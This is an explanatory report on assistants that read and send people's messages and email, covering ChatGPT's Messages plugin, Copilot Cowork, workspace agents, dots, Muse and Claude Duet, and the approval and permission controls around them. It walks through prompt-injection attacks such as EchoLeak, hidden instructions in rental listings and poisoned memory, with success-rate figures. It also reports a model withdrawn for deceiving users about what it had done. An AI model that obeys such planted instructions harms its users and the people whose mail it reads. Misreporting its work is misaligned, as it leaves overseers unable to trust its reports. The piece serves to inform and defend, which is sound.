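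The owners had bought a phone specifically to let an assistant use their apps, but the makers of those apps could still refuse it access despite the owners' permission. In 2026 Lawfare described a fierce debate, in China and elsewhere, over the sweeping permissions that such assistants need.

### ChatGPT in Messages on the Mac

On August 20, 2026, OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read, search and send texts through Apple's Messages app. It runs on Macs with Apple chips, not on iPhones, but it covers the same iMessage, SMS and RCS conversations that people have on their phones. It works in ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for longer tasks, and in its coding assistant Codex, but not in ordinary chats. OpenAI suggests asking it, for example, to check the user's calendar and reply to a friend with a few free evenings, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Read and Send iMessages on Mac*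 (2026).

By default, ChatGPT's Apple Messages plugin requires the user to approve both the message and its recipients before sending, according to the August release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026). The prompt offers "Allow once" or "Always allow sending to this chat". The second option applies to only one conversation, so a user could let ChatGPT text their partner without approval and still check every message to their landlord. OpenAI warns that this standing permission removes the final review, and users can withdraw it in the settings, as iClarified's *ChatGPT for Mac Adds Apple Messages Plugin* (2026) reported. Because of a bug, if the user has turned off approval prompts for a whole task, the plugin may be unable to show the confirmation it needs, and the message may not be sent.

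Reading is less tightly controlled than sending. Apple built no special interface for the plugin, so the plugin relies on three general Mac permissions. AppleScript lets one program send commands to another, Accessibility lets a program operate other apps' windows, and Full Disk Access opens files across the computer, including the stored messages. The plugin therefore combines something like an exposed action with something like screen control. OpenAI says ChatGPT reads messages only when a request calls for them and doesn't build an index of them. Those limits depend on how OpenAI's software behaves, since the permissions would allow much more.

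The other people in those conversations are not asked for permission. *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (Sataua, 2026) quoted the security specialist Paul Walsh, who compared the plugin to spyware and pointed out that his contacts would never learn he had installed it. Dave Richardson of the security company Lookout thought "spyware" was a little too strong because the feature is off by default and users have to grant access, but he agreed that it brings significant risk. Encryption protects messages only while they travel between devices, so any software with the right permissions can read them once they arrive.

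A friend who takes a screenshot exposes one chosen exchange, while the plugin makes years of messages searchable with a single request. ChatGPT's desktop app stores its conversations on the Mac by default. If the user chooses cloud storage, the texts quoted in a conversation are stored there too, and may remain until the user deletes the conversation. An employer can block the plugin on a company account, but a friend who texts with the user has no setting to block it.

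### Apple's dispute with the European Union

Apple, too, can withhold access from users who want it. When it announced Siri AI, it said the assistant would not come to iPhones and iPads in the European Union with iOS 27. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest technology platforms to open up to competitors. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), the company complained that regulators had rejected all its proposals for supporting rival assistants safely.

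Apple says the European Commission's reading of the law would require it to give any rival assistant the same access as Siri, which would let the rival read and send messages, make purchases, open files and act across installed apps. Apple had proposed that competitors reach these functions through an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, according to The Next Web's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*. The Commission's position is that users should decide for themselves whether to take the risk, as Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* summarised it.

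Pixel Envy found Apple's argument a little hollow, because the company was still launching Siri AI on the Mac, where outside software already has far more freedom. The Messages plugin, released ten weeks later, strengthens that objection by letting Mac users give OpenAI much of the access that Apple describes as too dangerous on a phone. Apple's worry is still real, because an assistant that acts through Siri's system has to pass the phone's risk check, while one with its own broad permissions might have only its maker's prompts. An intermediary could apply the same check to every assistant, but that would also let Apple decide what its competitors can do.

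## Assistants that an employer connects to company email

Someone who connects their own Gmail account to ChatGPT or Claude owns the mail, agrees to the access and can end it. At work, these roles are often split among different people. An administrator decides which assistants the staff can use, a colleague may set one up, and the mail it reads may come from employees and customers who had no part in either decision.

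The accountant who wanted to move Tuesday's appointment might work at a firm that uses Outlook and ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's version for large organisations. ChatGPT may then read everything the client sends to the firm, even if the client keeps every assistant out of their own mailbox.

### Who grants the access

Some of the things ChatGPT can do in Outlook require consent on behalf of the whole organisation. According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, the procedure goes roughly like this:

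1. An administrator of the firm's ChatGPT account reviews the permissions that the chosen Outlook actions need.
2. An administrator of the firm's Microsoft accounts, who may be somebody else, accepts or cancels the request. They can't strike out single permissions at this point, and one request may cover Outlook, Teams and SharePoint together.
3. The ChatGPT administrator turns on the actions that staff may use.
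4. The accountant connects their own Outlook account.

The accountant makes only the last of these decisions, and may not make even that one if the mailbox is shared. Since April 2026, ChatGPT has been able to read and move messages in shared Outlook mailboxes and send plain-text email from them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026). If ten people share the firm's enquiries mailbox and one of them connects ChatGPT, ChatGPT can read what the other nine wrote and received there.

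Administrators can also restrict access by choosing which roles may use an app, which reading and writing actions it offers, and whether actions that OpenAI adds later are on by default. Where the control is available, they can keep emails with certain sensitivity labels away from ChatGPT, although it doesn't check for labels inside attachments. An Enterprise customer can ask OpenAI to stop staff from connecting their work email to a ChatGPT account outside the company, but existing connections will keep working.

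These controls are easy to misread. Since August, employees have had every permission that any of their ordinary custom roles allows, so an accountant can still use a feature that is switched off for accountants if they also have a manager's role that allows it. A person may not review every request for access, either. OpenAI's *Introducing Admin plugin* describes a tool that can automatically grant requests for features when they meet criteria an administrator has set, and pass the exceptions on for review.

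The employer can also see much of what the accountant does with the assistant. OpenAI gives Enterprise customers access to records of ChatGPT conversations and actions for compliance. Since October, employees have been able to lock a chat with a four-digit PIN, which hides it from their ordinary chat history, but it still appears in those records.

### Agents that colleagues build

A workspace agent is an assistant that one employee builds for a recurring job and can share with others. OpenAI announced these agents in April 2026 and made them generally available in May. The builder describes the job in plain language, reviews a draft plan, connects the apps and tests the result. *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's own sales team, whose agent researches potential customers and drafts follow-up emails in the salesperson's inbox. Workspace agents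 were off for enterprise accounts at launch, and administrators decide who may use, build and publish them.

The builder also decides what starts the agent. It can run when a colleague asks, on a schedule, when other company software calls it, or when somebody posts in a Slack channel. In Slack, the builder can have it respond to every message or only when people mention it. If it responds to every message, a colleague can start it by accident.

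According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, an agent's builder can require each person to sign in with their own account or give the agent one connection that everybody shares. Agents in Slack must use the shared connection, because Slack can't pause a run while each person signs in.

Suppose the accountant builds an agent to answer colleagues' questions about clients, connects it to their own mailbox and adds it to a Slack channel. Anyone who can use the agent in that channel may be able to get information from the accountant's mail or act in the accountant's name. OpenAI warns of this risk and recommends a service account, which belongs to a job instead of a person, with access only to what the agent needs.

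The accountant agreed to this access, but perhaps not to all its consequences. New people join Slack channels, and any colleague the accountant allows to edit the agent can rewrite its instructions and publish the new version. While the agent is live in Slack, only its owner can add or change its apps, so an editor can't connect it to a second mailbox but can change what it does with the first.

### Tasks that an incoming email can start

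On July 9, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Work, an agent that can work on a project for hours (*ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work*, 2026). Enterprise administrators had a two-week preview during which it was off by default. After that, it was on unless they had turned it off.

Work can run tasks on a schedule, and since August it has also been able to start one in response to a new Gmail message, a post in a Slack channel to which somebody has added ChatGPT, or activity on a proposed code change in GitHub. OpenAI has been more cautious with these event-triggered tasks than with Work itself. They are off by default, and an enterprise administrator has to allow them. A new Outlook email can't start a task, so the accountant's firm could only run one on a schedule, such as every hour, to handle its email.

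In a company that uses Gmail, scheduled tasks can run up to 30 times an hour and 720 times a day for one user, according to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*. Nobody will look closely at 720 runs a day. If an action needs approval, the task pauses until the user reviews it, which is a stronger protection than a warning. But a prompt that appears at 2 a.m. can delay the task until morning, and people who find that annoying have a reason to look for a setting with fewer prompts.

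In September OpenAI added team tasks, which a group of colleagues can maintain together. An administrator sets up the connections and a team owner enables them, so teammates needn't connect their own accounts. The connected account determines what the task can read, and any authorised teammate can update the instructions. This helps the company because the task doesn't depend on one person, but it also means that someone other than the person who set the original instructions may later decide what the task does with the mail.

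### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft runs both Outlook and its assistant, Copilot, much as Google runs both Gmail and Gemini. Copilot works within each employee's existing permissions, but these may cover thousands of files in shared folders that the employee has never looked for. An assistant that searches the whole organisation can find them in one request.

Microsoft has expanded what Copilot does with email in steps, often without administrators having to do anything. From December 2025, Copilot could archive, flag and mark messages as read on request. In early 2026, Microsoft began extending Copilot Chat in Outlook from a single email thread to the user's entire inbox, calendar and meetings. It also planned to let licensed users draft and send Outlook email from inside the chat starting in May, with the feature on by default. In April, for customers in its early-access programme outside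 the EU, Microsoft let Copilot take actions in the inbox by default, including creating rules that sort later mail. Users could switch back to a version that only chats.

Copilot Cowork, the more ambitious product, is an agent that carries out jobs with many steps. It can send, reply to and forward email, schedule or decline meetings, post in Teams, and create, edit and move files. It can't delete files or folders in OneDrive or SharePoint, although Microsoft listed deleting emails among its abilities during the preview.

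Microsoft switched Cowork on automatically for eligible organisations during the preview, according to its *Copilot Cowork now available in Frontier*. When the general release came in June 2026, Cowork was off until an administrator enabled it, CRN Asia's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork launches worldwide* reported. The new default is more cautious, but safety may not be the main reason for the change. Microsoft had also started charging for Cowork by usage, and few finance departments would want a service billed that way to be switched on automatically.

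### When an email needs approval

All these products can ask for approval before they send an email, but different people can remove the requirement.

| Assistant | Starting rule for sending email | Who can relax it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT conversations in a company account | OpenAI's software may ask for approval or refuse | An administrator, who for some apps can allow all actions |
| Workspace agent | Somebody approves each action that changes anything | The agent's builder, who for some apps can choose "Never ask" |
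| Copilot Cowork | The user sees a preview and approves it | The user, for the rest of one conversation or in advance for a scheduled task |

An administrator could confuse the first two rows. The accountant's firm may choose "Always ask" for Outlook, but that setting covers only ChatGPT conversations. A workspace agent asks for approval only when its builder has told it to, so it could still send email that nobody has approved. To prevent that, the administrator has to turn off the sending action or restrict who can build and publish agents.

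OpenAI's April announcement described approval before sending email as something "you can require". A week later, OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) described approval as the default for actions that change things, and added that builders can configure it. One employee can therefore remove the approval step, and the agent may then send unchecked emails in another employee's name.

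An ordinary employee has less freedom in a normal ChatGPT conversation. OpenAI doesn't offer members of company accounts the lasting "Always allow" button that some personal users get. In Cowork, "Don't ask again" similarly lasts only until the end of the conversation.

Scheduled tasks in Cowork are harder to reconcile with that limit. Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* (2026) says that Copilot may collect the necessary approvals during setup so that a task can run unattended later. If the accountant schedules a weekly reminder to clients with unpaid bills and approves it at setup, the accountant agrees to emails that Copilot hasn't written yet, to clients who may not owe anything yet. Microsoft's *Application card* calls approval the main safety mechanism and says it "ensures no irreversible action is taken without explicit human consent". That is true of the reminders only if consent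 to a kind of email counts as consent to every email of that kind. Microsoft also tells users that they are responsible for whatever Copilot does on their behalf.

### Who can stop the assistant

In October 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat an advanced model like a powerful insider who might make mistakes or come under somebody else's control. He said an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task, The Next Web reported. The month before, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models. According to THE Journal, the draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

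Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it doesn't cover every model in Microsoft's products. At its general release, Cowork ran on Anthropic's Claude models, according to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026). However, the user can pause Cowork after the current step, interrupt it immediately or cancel the task, and these controls don't depend on what a model has learned about shutdown. With OpenAI's workspace agents, administrators can suspend an agent.

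In a company, the "authorised" people are the employee who gave the task and probably the administrators, but not a client whose tax details are in the accountant's inbox or a colleague whose messages are in the shared mailbox. Such clients and colleagues can complain to the firm, but they can't control the assistant themselves and may not know that it is reading their mail.

### Mail from strangers

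Anyone who knows a company's email address can send text that its assistant will read. If a prompt injection in that text works, the sender gains some of the control that the company meant to give its staff. An event-triggered task gives the sender a little more, because they can also choose when the assistant starts work. Limiting the trigger to certain senders or subjects helps, but a stranger can write a matching subject line, and a criminal who has broken into a client's account will pass a check on the sender.

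In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An incoming email could cause Copilot to leak company data to an outsider without the recipient clicking on anything. Requiring the user's approval before Copilot sent an email would not have prevented the leak. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers before the disclosure, and reported no evidence that anyone had used it against customers.

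How often a current assistant would fall for such a message may depend on its model. In the Trajectory Labs test of coding assistants described earlier, no attack succeeded against Anthropic's newest models, but some did against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. ChatGPT Work launched on the GPT-5.6 family, though OpenAI has since added newer models.

Zero successes in 720 attempts is an excellent result, but it doesn't rule out risk. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate would be below about 0.4%, with 95% confidence. But they came from only 72 scenarios. If repeated runs of a scenario tend to end the same way, the test is closer to 72 independent attempts than 720, and the upper limit rises to about 4%.

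The success rate for a single attempted attack can make an inbox look safer than it is. In November 2025 Anthropic published results for its Claude Opus 4.5 model on a set of very strong attacks that the security company Gray Swan had developed. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred would have succeeded about 99% of the time, so the model must have resisted some attacks quite consistently. Still, a criminal can send a hundred emails for almost nothing. The model is a year old, and newer ones may do much better.

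Microsoft tested whether attackers could manipulate Cowork into emailing the wrong people or skipping approval. Cowork's application card describes the methods and what a good result would look like, but doesn't give the scores, so a company choosing between Cowork and ChatGPT can't use it to compare how well they resist such manipulation.

Microsoft and OpenAI each use several defences. Microsoft combines approval prompts with filters that try to recognise harmful content, and asks users to watch for unfamiliar approval requests or visits to unexpected websites. That advice is of little use for tasks that run unattended. OpenAI's auto-review feature uses another model to check important actions before they happen, partly to prevent unauthorised sharing of sensitive information. OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards don't eliminate the risk of prompt injection.

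A more dependable defence for workspace agents is a fixed limit on what the agent can do, which still applies if an attack fools it. OpenAI calls these limits action constraints. A builder can, for example, let an agent email only addresses at the company's own domain. The builder describes the restriction in plain language, ChatGPT turns it into a rule, and the builder checks the rule before it takes effect. Administrators can also set such limits for the whole workspace.

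That rule stops a hijacked agent from emailing the client list to a stranger, however persuasive the stranger's message was, but it doesn't restrict what the agent reads. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that may not search email for the word "confidential" but can still receive an email containing the word through a different search. A limit on email also doesn't stop data from leaving through another connected app, so the builder has to consider each app.

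The bigger drawback is that the rule prevents much of the work a company might want done. An agent can summarise client emails for colleagues without writing to outsiders, but an agent that replies to clients has to write to addresses at hundreds of different domains. For that job, the accountant's firm would do better to keep the approval prompt and have somebody read each reply, including the recipient's name.

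## ChatGPT dots, assistants that keep working between conversations

OpenAI introduced dots on September 29, 2026, as always-on assistants in ChatGPT. A dot keeps working after its user closes the chat, and it can start a task without a new request. It works for one person and can take on almost any task that person gives it, whereas a workspace agent does a particular job for a team. OpenAI draws dots as fuzzy, brightly coloured creatures, and users can name them.

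Each dot has its own computer and web browser on OpenAI's machines, so it can keep working while the user's laptop is shut. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reported that a dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps and carry context between ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Teams. Users can also text or talk to it, and it learns their preferences and ways of thinking over time, according to the Japanese version of the launch announcement, OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026).

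Most of these abilities had already appeared separately in OpenAI's products. Operator had a browser, ChatGPT Work could spend hours on a project, and Pulse chose topics and researched them overnight. But Pulse didn't act on what it found, and ChatGPT Work started only after a request or a trigger the user had set. A dot can identify something that needs attention and start working on it without a request or trigger.

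### Who has a dot

OpenAI first released dots to people on ChatGPT Pro, which starts at $100 a month, and to some company accounts, with one dot per user. According to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026), Sam Altman said OpenAI started small because dots need a lot of computing power and because a limited release would help the company and its users learn how people use them.

OpenAI tested dots with selected ChatGPT Plus subscribers in November and opened them to the whole $20-a-month plan on December 2, according to Keverenge's *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (2026), though users must be at least 18, according to Xcelcor, a security site, in *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). OpenAI told Ortiz that more efficient models had made the expansion possible, which addresses cost, one of its reasons for starting small. The other was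 to learn how people use dots, and nine weeks is a short time to learn that about an assistant meant to run for months.

The December release also extended dots to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. On ChatGPT Enterprise they are on by default, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, whereas workspace agents were off for enterprise accounts at launch. A company now offers dots to its staff unless it turns them off. The default doesn't give dots access to anyone's email, though, because a dot works only in the apps its user chooses to connect, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026).

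### What a dot may start unasked

At the launch, Fried (2026) explained in *Meet OpenAI's "dots"* that users give a dot goals and set boundaries for what it can do on its own. The dot works in the background and contacts the user when it needs attention or more detail. If the goal is broad, such as keeping household bills down, the dot will choose many of the tasks itself. OpenAI presents this as the main attraction, promising in its announcement that work will be finished before the user has thought to ask for it.

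OpenAI's own examples hand over different amounts of choice. When a dot watches apartment listings for something within the user's budget, it is doing a job the user gave it. But it may also notice that a TV the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. That could go roughly like this:

1. The dot finds the purchase, perhaps from a receipt in the user's email.
2. It sees that the price has dropped.
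3. It looks up the shop's price-match policy.
4. It tells the user and asks whether to request a refund.
5. The user agrees, and the dot starts the request.

The user makes only the decision that has consequences outside the account. By then, the dot has already chosen to read the old receipts. Most people would be glad to get $300, but they might feel differently if the dot read a bill from a clinic or a divorce lawyer. The prompt in step 4 can't prevent that because it comes after the reading. Anyone who minds would have to keep the dot out of their inbox or set a boundary in advance.

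Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, tried a dot called Kicker and was impressed. According to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), which summarises Newton's account, Kicker drafted an email to a lawyer about a new vacation policy and answered a bookkeeper's questions. To help fill out an insurance broker's document, it found the lease, researched city websites and checked budget documents. It also declined a request from a radio show that clashed with Newton's schedule.

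Declining the radio show is the kind of harmless decision that safety checks allow, but leaving it to an assistant still gives up some control. A person might have moved another appointment to make room for the interview, and the producer may not ask again. Newton kept that choice if he approved the refusal, whereas a general instruction to decline anything that clashed would have meant deciding before he knew what the invitation was.

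### Custom Rules, approvals and takeover

OpenAI's *Introducing dots* promises users that they are "always in control". Part of that control comes from Custom Rules, which let users set preferences for how the dot acts. Suppose a user's rules let the dot reschedule appointments whenever the other person asks, but forbid changes to Friday afternoons. When the accountant emails to move Tuesday's appointment to Thursday, the dot can agree straight away. This spares the user a prompt every time somebody's plans change, but it also commits them to Thursday before they know about the request. Rules like this suit decisions the user would make the same way every time, which often isn't true of how to use a free afternoon.

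OpenAI also has its own requirements, which are stricter for more serious actions. Xcelcor listed several from OpenAI's help pages.

| Action | What the user has to do |
|---|---|
| Open a website for the first time | Approve it, under the "Always ask" setting |
| Compare prices or listings there | Nothing more |
| Sign in with a saved login | Approve it once, until the session expires |
| Start a price-match request | Approve it |
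| Pay for something or make a booking | Approve it |
| Change a password or transfer money | Take over and do it personally |

Some actions don't fit this table well. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* distinguishes between letting AI find a better deal on an internet bill and letting it sign the customer up with a new provider. Signing up may require no payment that day but still bind the user for two years. A well-behaved dot would treat the contract as sensitive and ask first. A user who doesn't want to rely on that has good reason to set a rule against new contracts.

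The approvals also differ in strength. OpenAI says a dot is "designed to ask" before a payment or booking, the same cautious wording that Google uses for Gemini. Purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, available to Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States, are safer because each one needs Face ID or a similar check. User takeover may be stronger still, depending on what makes the dot stop. If the dot has to recognise the transfer page and hand over control, it could miss an unusual one. Many banks ask for a code from the customer's phone before paying somebody new, which protects the money even if the assistant misjudges the page.

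OpenAI also runs a separate check before a dot acts. The model that chose an action is unreliable at reviewing it, because if hidden text on a web page misled the model, it will probably approve the action. A separate check is more likely to catch an action that doesn't match what the user wanted, unless the same text misleads it too.

### How one sign-in becomes a standing permission

In August 2026, ChatGPT Work's browser became able to use some websites that require a login and to stay signed in for later tasks, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*. Since December 2, dots have been able to sign in with the user's saved passwords. These can come from ChatGPT's own password manager, a connected 1Password account, or the password manager built into an iPhone or Android phone.

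Suppose a dot is watching the user's internet bill, and the user keeps the provider's password in 1Password:

1. The dot asks to sign in to the provider's website.
2. The user picks the saved login in 1Password, checks the web address and approves.
3. The dot's browser signs in. OpenAI says the AI model doesn't see the password.
4. The dot reads the bill and reports that the price has gone up.
5. A week later, the dot goes back to look for a discount. The session is still valid, so it gets in without asking.

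The approval at step 2 gave the dot standing permission to enter the account, though the user probably had in mind a single visit to look at one bill. The Messages plugin for the Mac has separate buttons for allowing one message and for giving standing permission, but with a sign-in, one approval both allows the immediate visit and gives standing permission.

How long this permission lasts depends on the website, not on the user or OpenAI. Banks often sign people out after a few minutes of inactivity, while shops and webmail services may keep them signed in for weeks. Some sites extend the session with every visit, so a dot that visits regularly might never have to ask again.

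The "Always ask" setting makes the dot ask only before it opens a new site. By step 5 the dot has already opened the provider's site, so the setting doesn't solve this problem. It is still the best of the three website settings for most people, and OpenAI advises against "Always allow".

A sign-in also gives a dot broader access than a connector does, because no permission scopes limit what the dot's browser can do on a website. The site treats the dot as the signed-in customer and lets it do anything the customer could. A dot sent to read a bill can also find the user's address and open the page for changing the contract, and only OpenAI's rules and the dot's judgement keep it from going further. If a user signed a dot in to webmail this way, the limits on their Gmail connector wouldn't apply in the browser. Xcelcor found that OpenAI hasn't published a list of the websites that dots can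 sign in to, so users can't easily tell beforehand which sites this might affect.

Hiding the password from the model is still worthwhile. A hijacked dot can't reveal a password it never received, which matters a great deal to people who reuse passwords across sites. But an attacker who controls a dot that is already signed in doesn't need the password. OpenAI also warns that the protection doesn't cover passwords users paste into the chat or keep in a document. A dot with access to someone's files could find such a document on its own.

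Xcelcor recommends starting with a site where a mistake would do little harm and leaving the bank for later. After a one-off job, it would also make sense to sign the dot out by clearing the site's cookies in the cloud browser's settings. Disconnecting 1Password stops the dot from getting more logins there, but a session that is already open may well continue because it doesn't need the password again.

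### An email address of its own

Keverenge reported on December 2 that dots will soon get their own email addresses. A user will be able to copy their dot into a thread about scheduling a meeting, and the dot will find a time that works for everyone.

Copying a dot into one conversation shares much less than connecting an inbox. The dot can receive mail at its own address without access to the user's Gmail, so someone could use it for scheduling while keeping the rest of their email private. They would still have to share a calendar or tell the dot when they are free. The dot may also see earlier messages in the conversation, because email replies often quote them. Other people in the thread can see the dot's address in the CC line, whereas the friends of someone who uses the Messages plugin may never find out about it.

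Replies are harder to get right, because four busy people rarely agree on the first time suggested and the dot may have to write several messages. Approving each one could take the user as much effort as arranging the meeting. If copying in the dot counts as permission to reply, it can keep replying in that thread without asking again. That seems a sensible compromise for meeting times, since the group is known and the user can read the messages. It would be less sensible if the permission covered every subject, because another participant could ask whom the user was meeting at three o'clock and the dot could answer.

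An email address also lets strangers reach the dot, because they can guess the address or see it in a forwarded thread. A dot would be safest if it replied only in threads where its user had copied it in, and passed anything else to the user without acting on it.

Dots may later help during meetings too. OpenAI is developing features that would have a dot write notes, reply to its user's questions in private and begin any follow-up work while people are still talking. Starting that work early can save time, but it is hard for a user to read an approval prompt carefully in the middle of a conversation.

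### Hidden instructions

Prompt injections can reach a dot through web pages, emails and documents. OpenAI's defences "help reduce the risk of malicious instructions causing an unwanted action", according to a help page that Xcelcor quoted, but they don't eliminate it.

In the apartment search, a dot may read hundreds of listings while its user is asleep, and almost anyone can post one. A listing could contain invisible instructions for any AI assistant to send a deposit and a copy of the renter's passport. The deposit should fail, because the user has to approve any payment and make any transfer themselves. The separate check has a fair chance of blocking the passport copy, which no landlord needs before a viewing.

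In a subtler listing, the landlord might ask only for the highest rent the user could pay. The dot has this figure from the user's search, and renters do sometimes tell landlords their budget, so the dot and the check might not treat sending it in an enquiry as sensitive. The landlord could then quote a higher rent, and the user might never learn why.

An always-on assistant reads far more text by strangers than one that answers a question and stops, and nobody is watching it for most of that time. It may also be signed in to several accounts at once. An attacker could store instructions in its memory, as in Apple's kitchen timer example, and the attack could then continue after the assistant has left the web page it came from. A dot's memory is also harder to check than a list of timers.

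### What the user can inspect, pause and delete

Dots gained an Activity view on December 2. It lists the dot's current and past tasks, and the user can select one to see each step. Keverenge described a profile page that also shows what the dot is monitoring in the background and lets the user remove tasks. Xcelcor suggests opening the Activity view once a week. That should be often enough to spot recurring mistakes, but too late to change a particular answer, such as one to a radio producer.

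A record of the steps a dot took is more useful than the dot's own account of its work. The day before the launch, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. Dots launched with the older GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI says is much better aligned. Such deception would be especially harmful in a dot, because its user is usually away and has to find out afterwards what happened. The user may also approve the next step based on the dot's report of the last one.

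The controls for stopping a dot are spread over several menus, and each stops something different.

| What the user wants to stop | Control | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| One task | Remove it on the dot's profile page | The dot's other tasks |
| All the dot's work, for now | Pause the dot | The dot itself, ready to resume |
| Access to a signed-in website | Clear that site's cookies | The saved login, which the user can approve again |
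| New logins from 1Password | Disconnect 1Password | Probably any session already open |
| Sharing of memories with ChatGPT | Turn off Memory in ChatGPT | What the dot already remembers |
| Use of the dot's work for training, on personal plans | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | The dot's access to apps and websites |

Anyone worried that a dot has gone wrong should pause it before doing anything else. The same menu has an option to delete it.

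Users have the least control over a dot's memory. A dot and ChatGPT share memories, so a remark in an unrelated chat can affect what the dot does later. According to the help page that Xcelcor quoted, users "currently cannot view, delete, or directly modify individual dot memories". If a dot has an incorrect memory that its user dislikes morning meetings, it may keep declining them. The user can correct the dot in conversation, but can't look through its memories to confirm that the error is gone.

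This weakens some of the other controls. A user can approve every payment and read every step in the Activity view and still be unable to see why the dot keeps proposing the same things. Custom Rules help a little, because users can state a preference instead of leaving the dot to infer it. But users tend to write rules for problems they have noticed, and the only effect of a mistaken memory may be that the dot never makes certain offers, which is hard to notice.

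## Meta's Muse and Claude Duet in everyday use

Meta and Anthropic released their always-on assistants, Muse and Claude Duet, about six weeks apart in the autumn of 2026. Like dots, they watch a person's accounts and can start work without a request, and both companies promise approval prompts before the riskier actions. The most detailed account of living with them is about whether the user hears about an email at all, a decision that no prompt covers.

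### Muse

Muse began rolling out in the United States on September 8, 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it is free for most uses and available in its own app, on the web and in WhatsApp. It runs on a separate virtual computer in the cloud, so it keeps working after the user closes the app.

Meta also uses the name Muse for its AI models, which makes the news about them confusing. The assistant launched on a model called Muse Spark. Version 1.3 of that model came out six days before the assistant (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues*, 2026). Muse Wonder, the subject of Pogorelec's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026), is also a model. Here, "Muse" alone always means the assistant.

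Before the launch, Android Authority described an App Store listing that pointed to connectors for Gmail, Google Calendar and health apps, and possibly for bank accounts. Users choose which apps to connect. For email, they also choose whether Muse may only read messages or also send them.

Muse makes suggestions without being asked. In one of Meta's examples, it turns a recipe video the user saved on Instagram into a grocery list. If the user shares a larger goal, such as selling a car for a good price, Muse draws up a plan and carries it out, which can include filling in forms and negotiating.

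Meta says Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase. A second agent, the Sentinel, runs separately from Muse on the same machine. Nothing Muse does reaches the internet without the Sentinel's approval, and the Sentinel asks the user when it needs to. It also treats permission to read differently from permission to write, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*. Users can review a record of everything Muse has done and plans to do. The plans are more useful because users can still object before Muse acts.

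Other companies may also object. The restaurant booking service Resy has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). A user could therefore lose their Resy account even if they approved the agent's booking.

### Claude Duet

Claude Duet is much harder to get than Muse. Anthropic opened a waitlist on October 21 for US subscribers to its Pro and Max plans. It sent invitations in waves and left out Team and Enterprise accounts, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Claude Duet Requires Approval for Sensitive Actions* (2026). Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) showed no wider release by November 6.

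Each morning Duet sends a short brief on the most important items in the user's connected apps. During the day it watches those apps and writes to the user only when something needs attention. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026), Duet is meant to judge what needs the user's attention, what can wait and when to ask before acting. Users previously made these three decisions themselves, and Anthropic presents Duet's judgement in making them as what makes it so helpful.

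Apps that users have already connected to Claude carry over to Duet. Suppose someone connected Gmail in the spring to look for a receipt, and Claude read the mail when asked. Once that person joins Duet, an assistant can watch the mailbox all day through the same connection. Anyone invited to Duet would be wise to review their connected apps before joining, because disconnecting an app later doesn't erase what Duet has already stored in its memory.

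The announcement promises that Duet checks with the user before it acts on their behalf. The detailed rules are narrower. As Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue*, set them out, they look like this:

| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Send a potentially sensitive message | Duet asks the user |
| Delete information | Duet asks the user |
| Make a payment or create an account | Duet asks the user every time |
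| Send health or financial details | The user must consent, and an instruction to send them can count |
| Share passwords, full card numbers or government ID numbers | Never, even if the user asks |
| Trade securities, move money between bank accounts or enter someone else's account | Never, even with approval |

The first row mentions only "potentially sensitive" messages, so others could go out without a prompt, after just an automated check of whether they match what the user wanted. Muse is stricter, at least as Meta describes it, because Meta lists sending an email among the actions that need the user's agreement and doesn't limit this to sensitive emails.

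Anthropic's reason for asking less often is approval fatigue, which it calls a serious issue because "too many requests teach people to tap through them". Its study of Claude Code testers supports this. Anthropic says it will keep adjusting the balance.

### Which decisions people give up

Handling an email involves at least four decisions, and people can hand each one to an assistant separately. If an accountant asks to move a Tuesday appointment to Thursday, sorting determines whether and how soon the user hears about the request. Drafting determines what the reply says, sending delivers it to the accountant, and committing binds the user to Thursday. Sending and committing often happen together, but a reply of "Thanks, I'll check" commits the user to nothing, and an assistant can commit the user through a booking form without sending any email.

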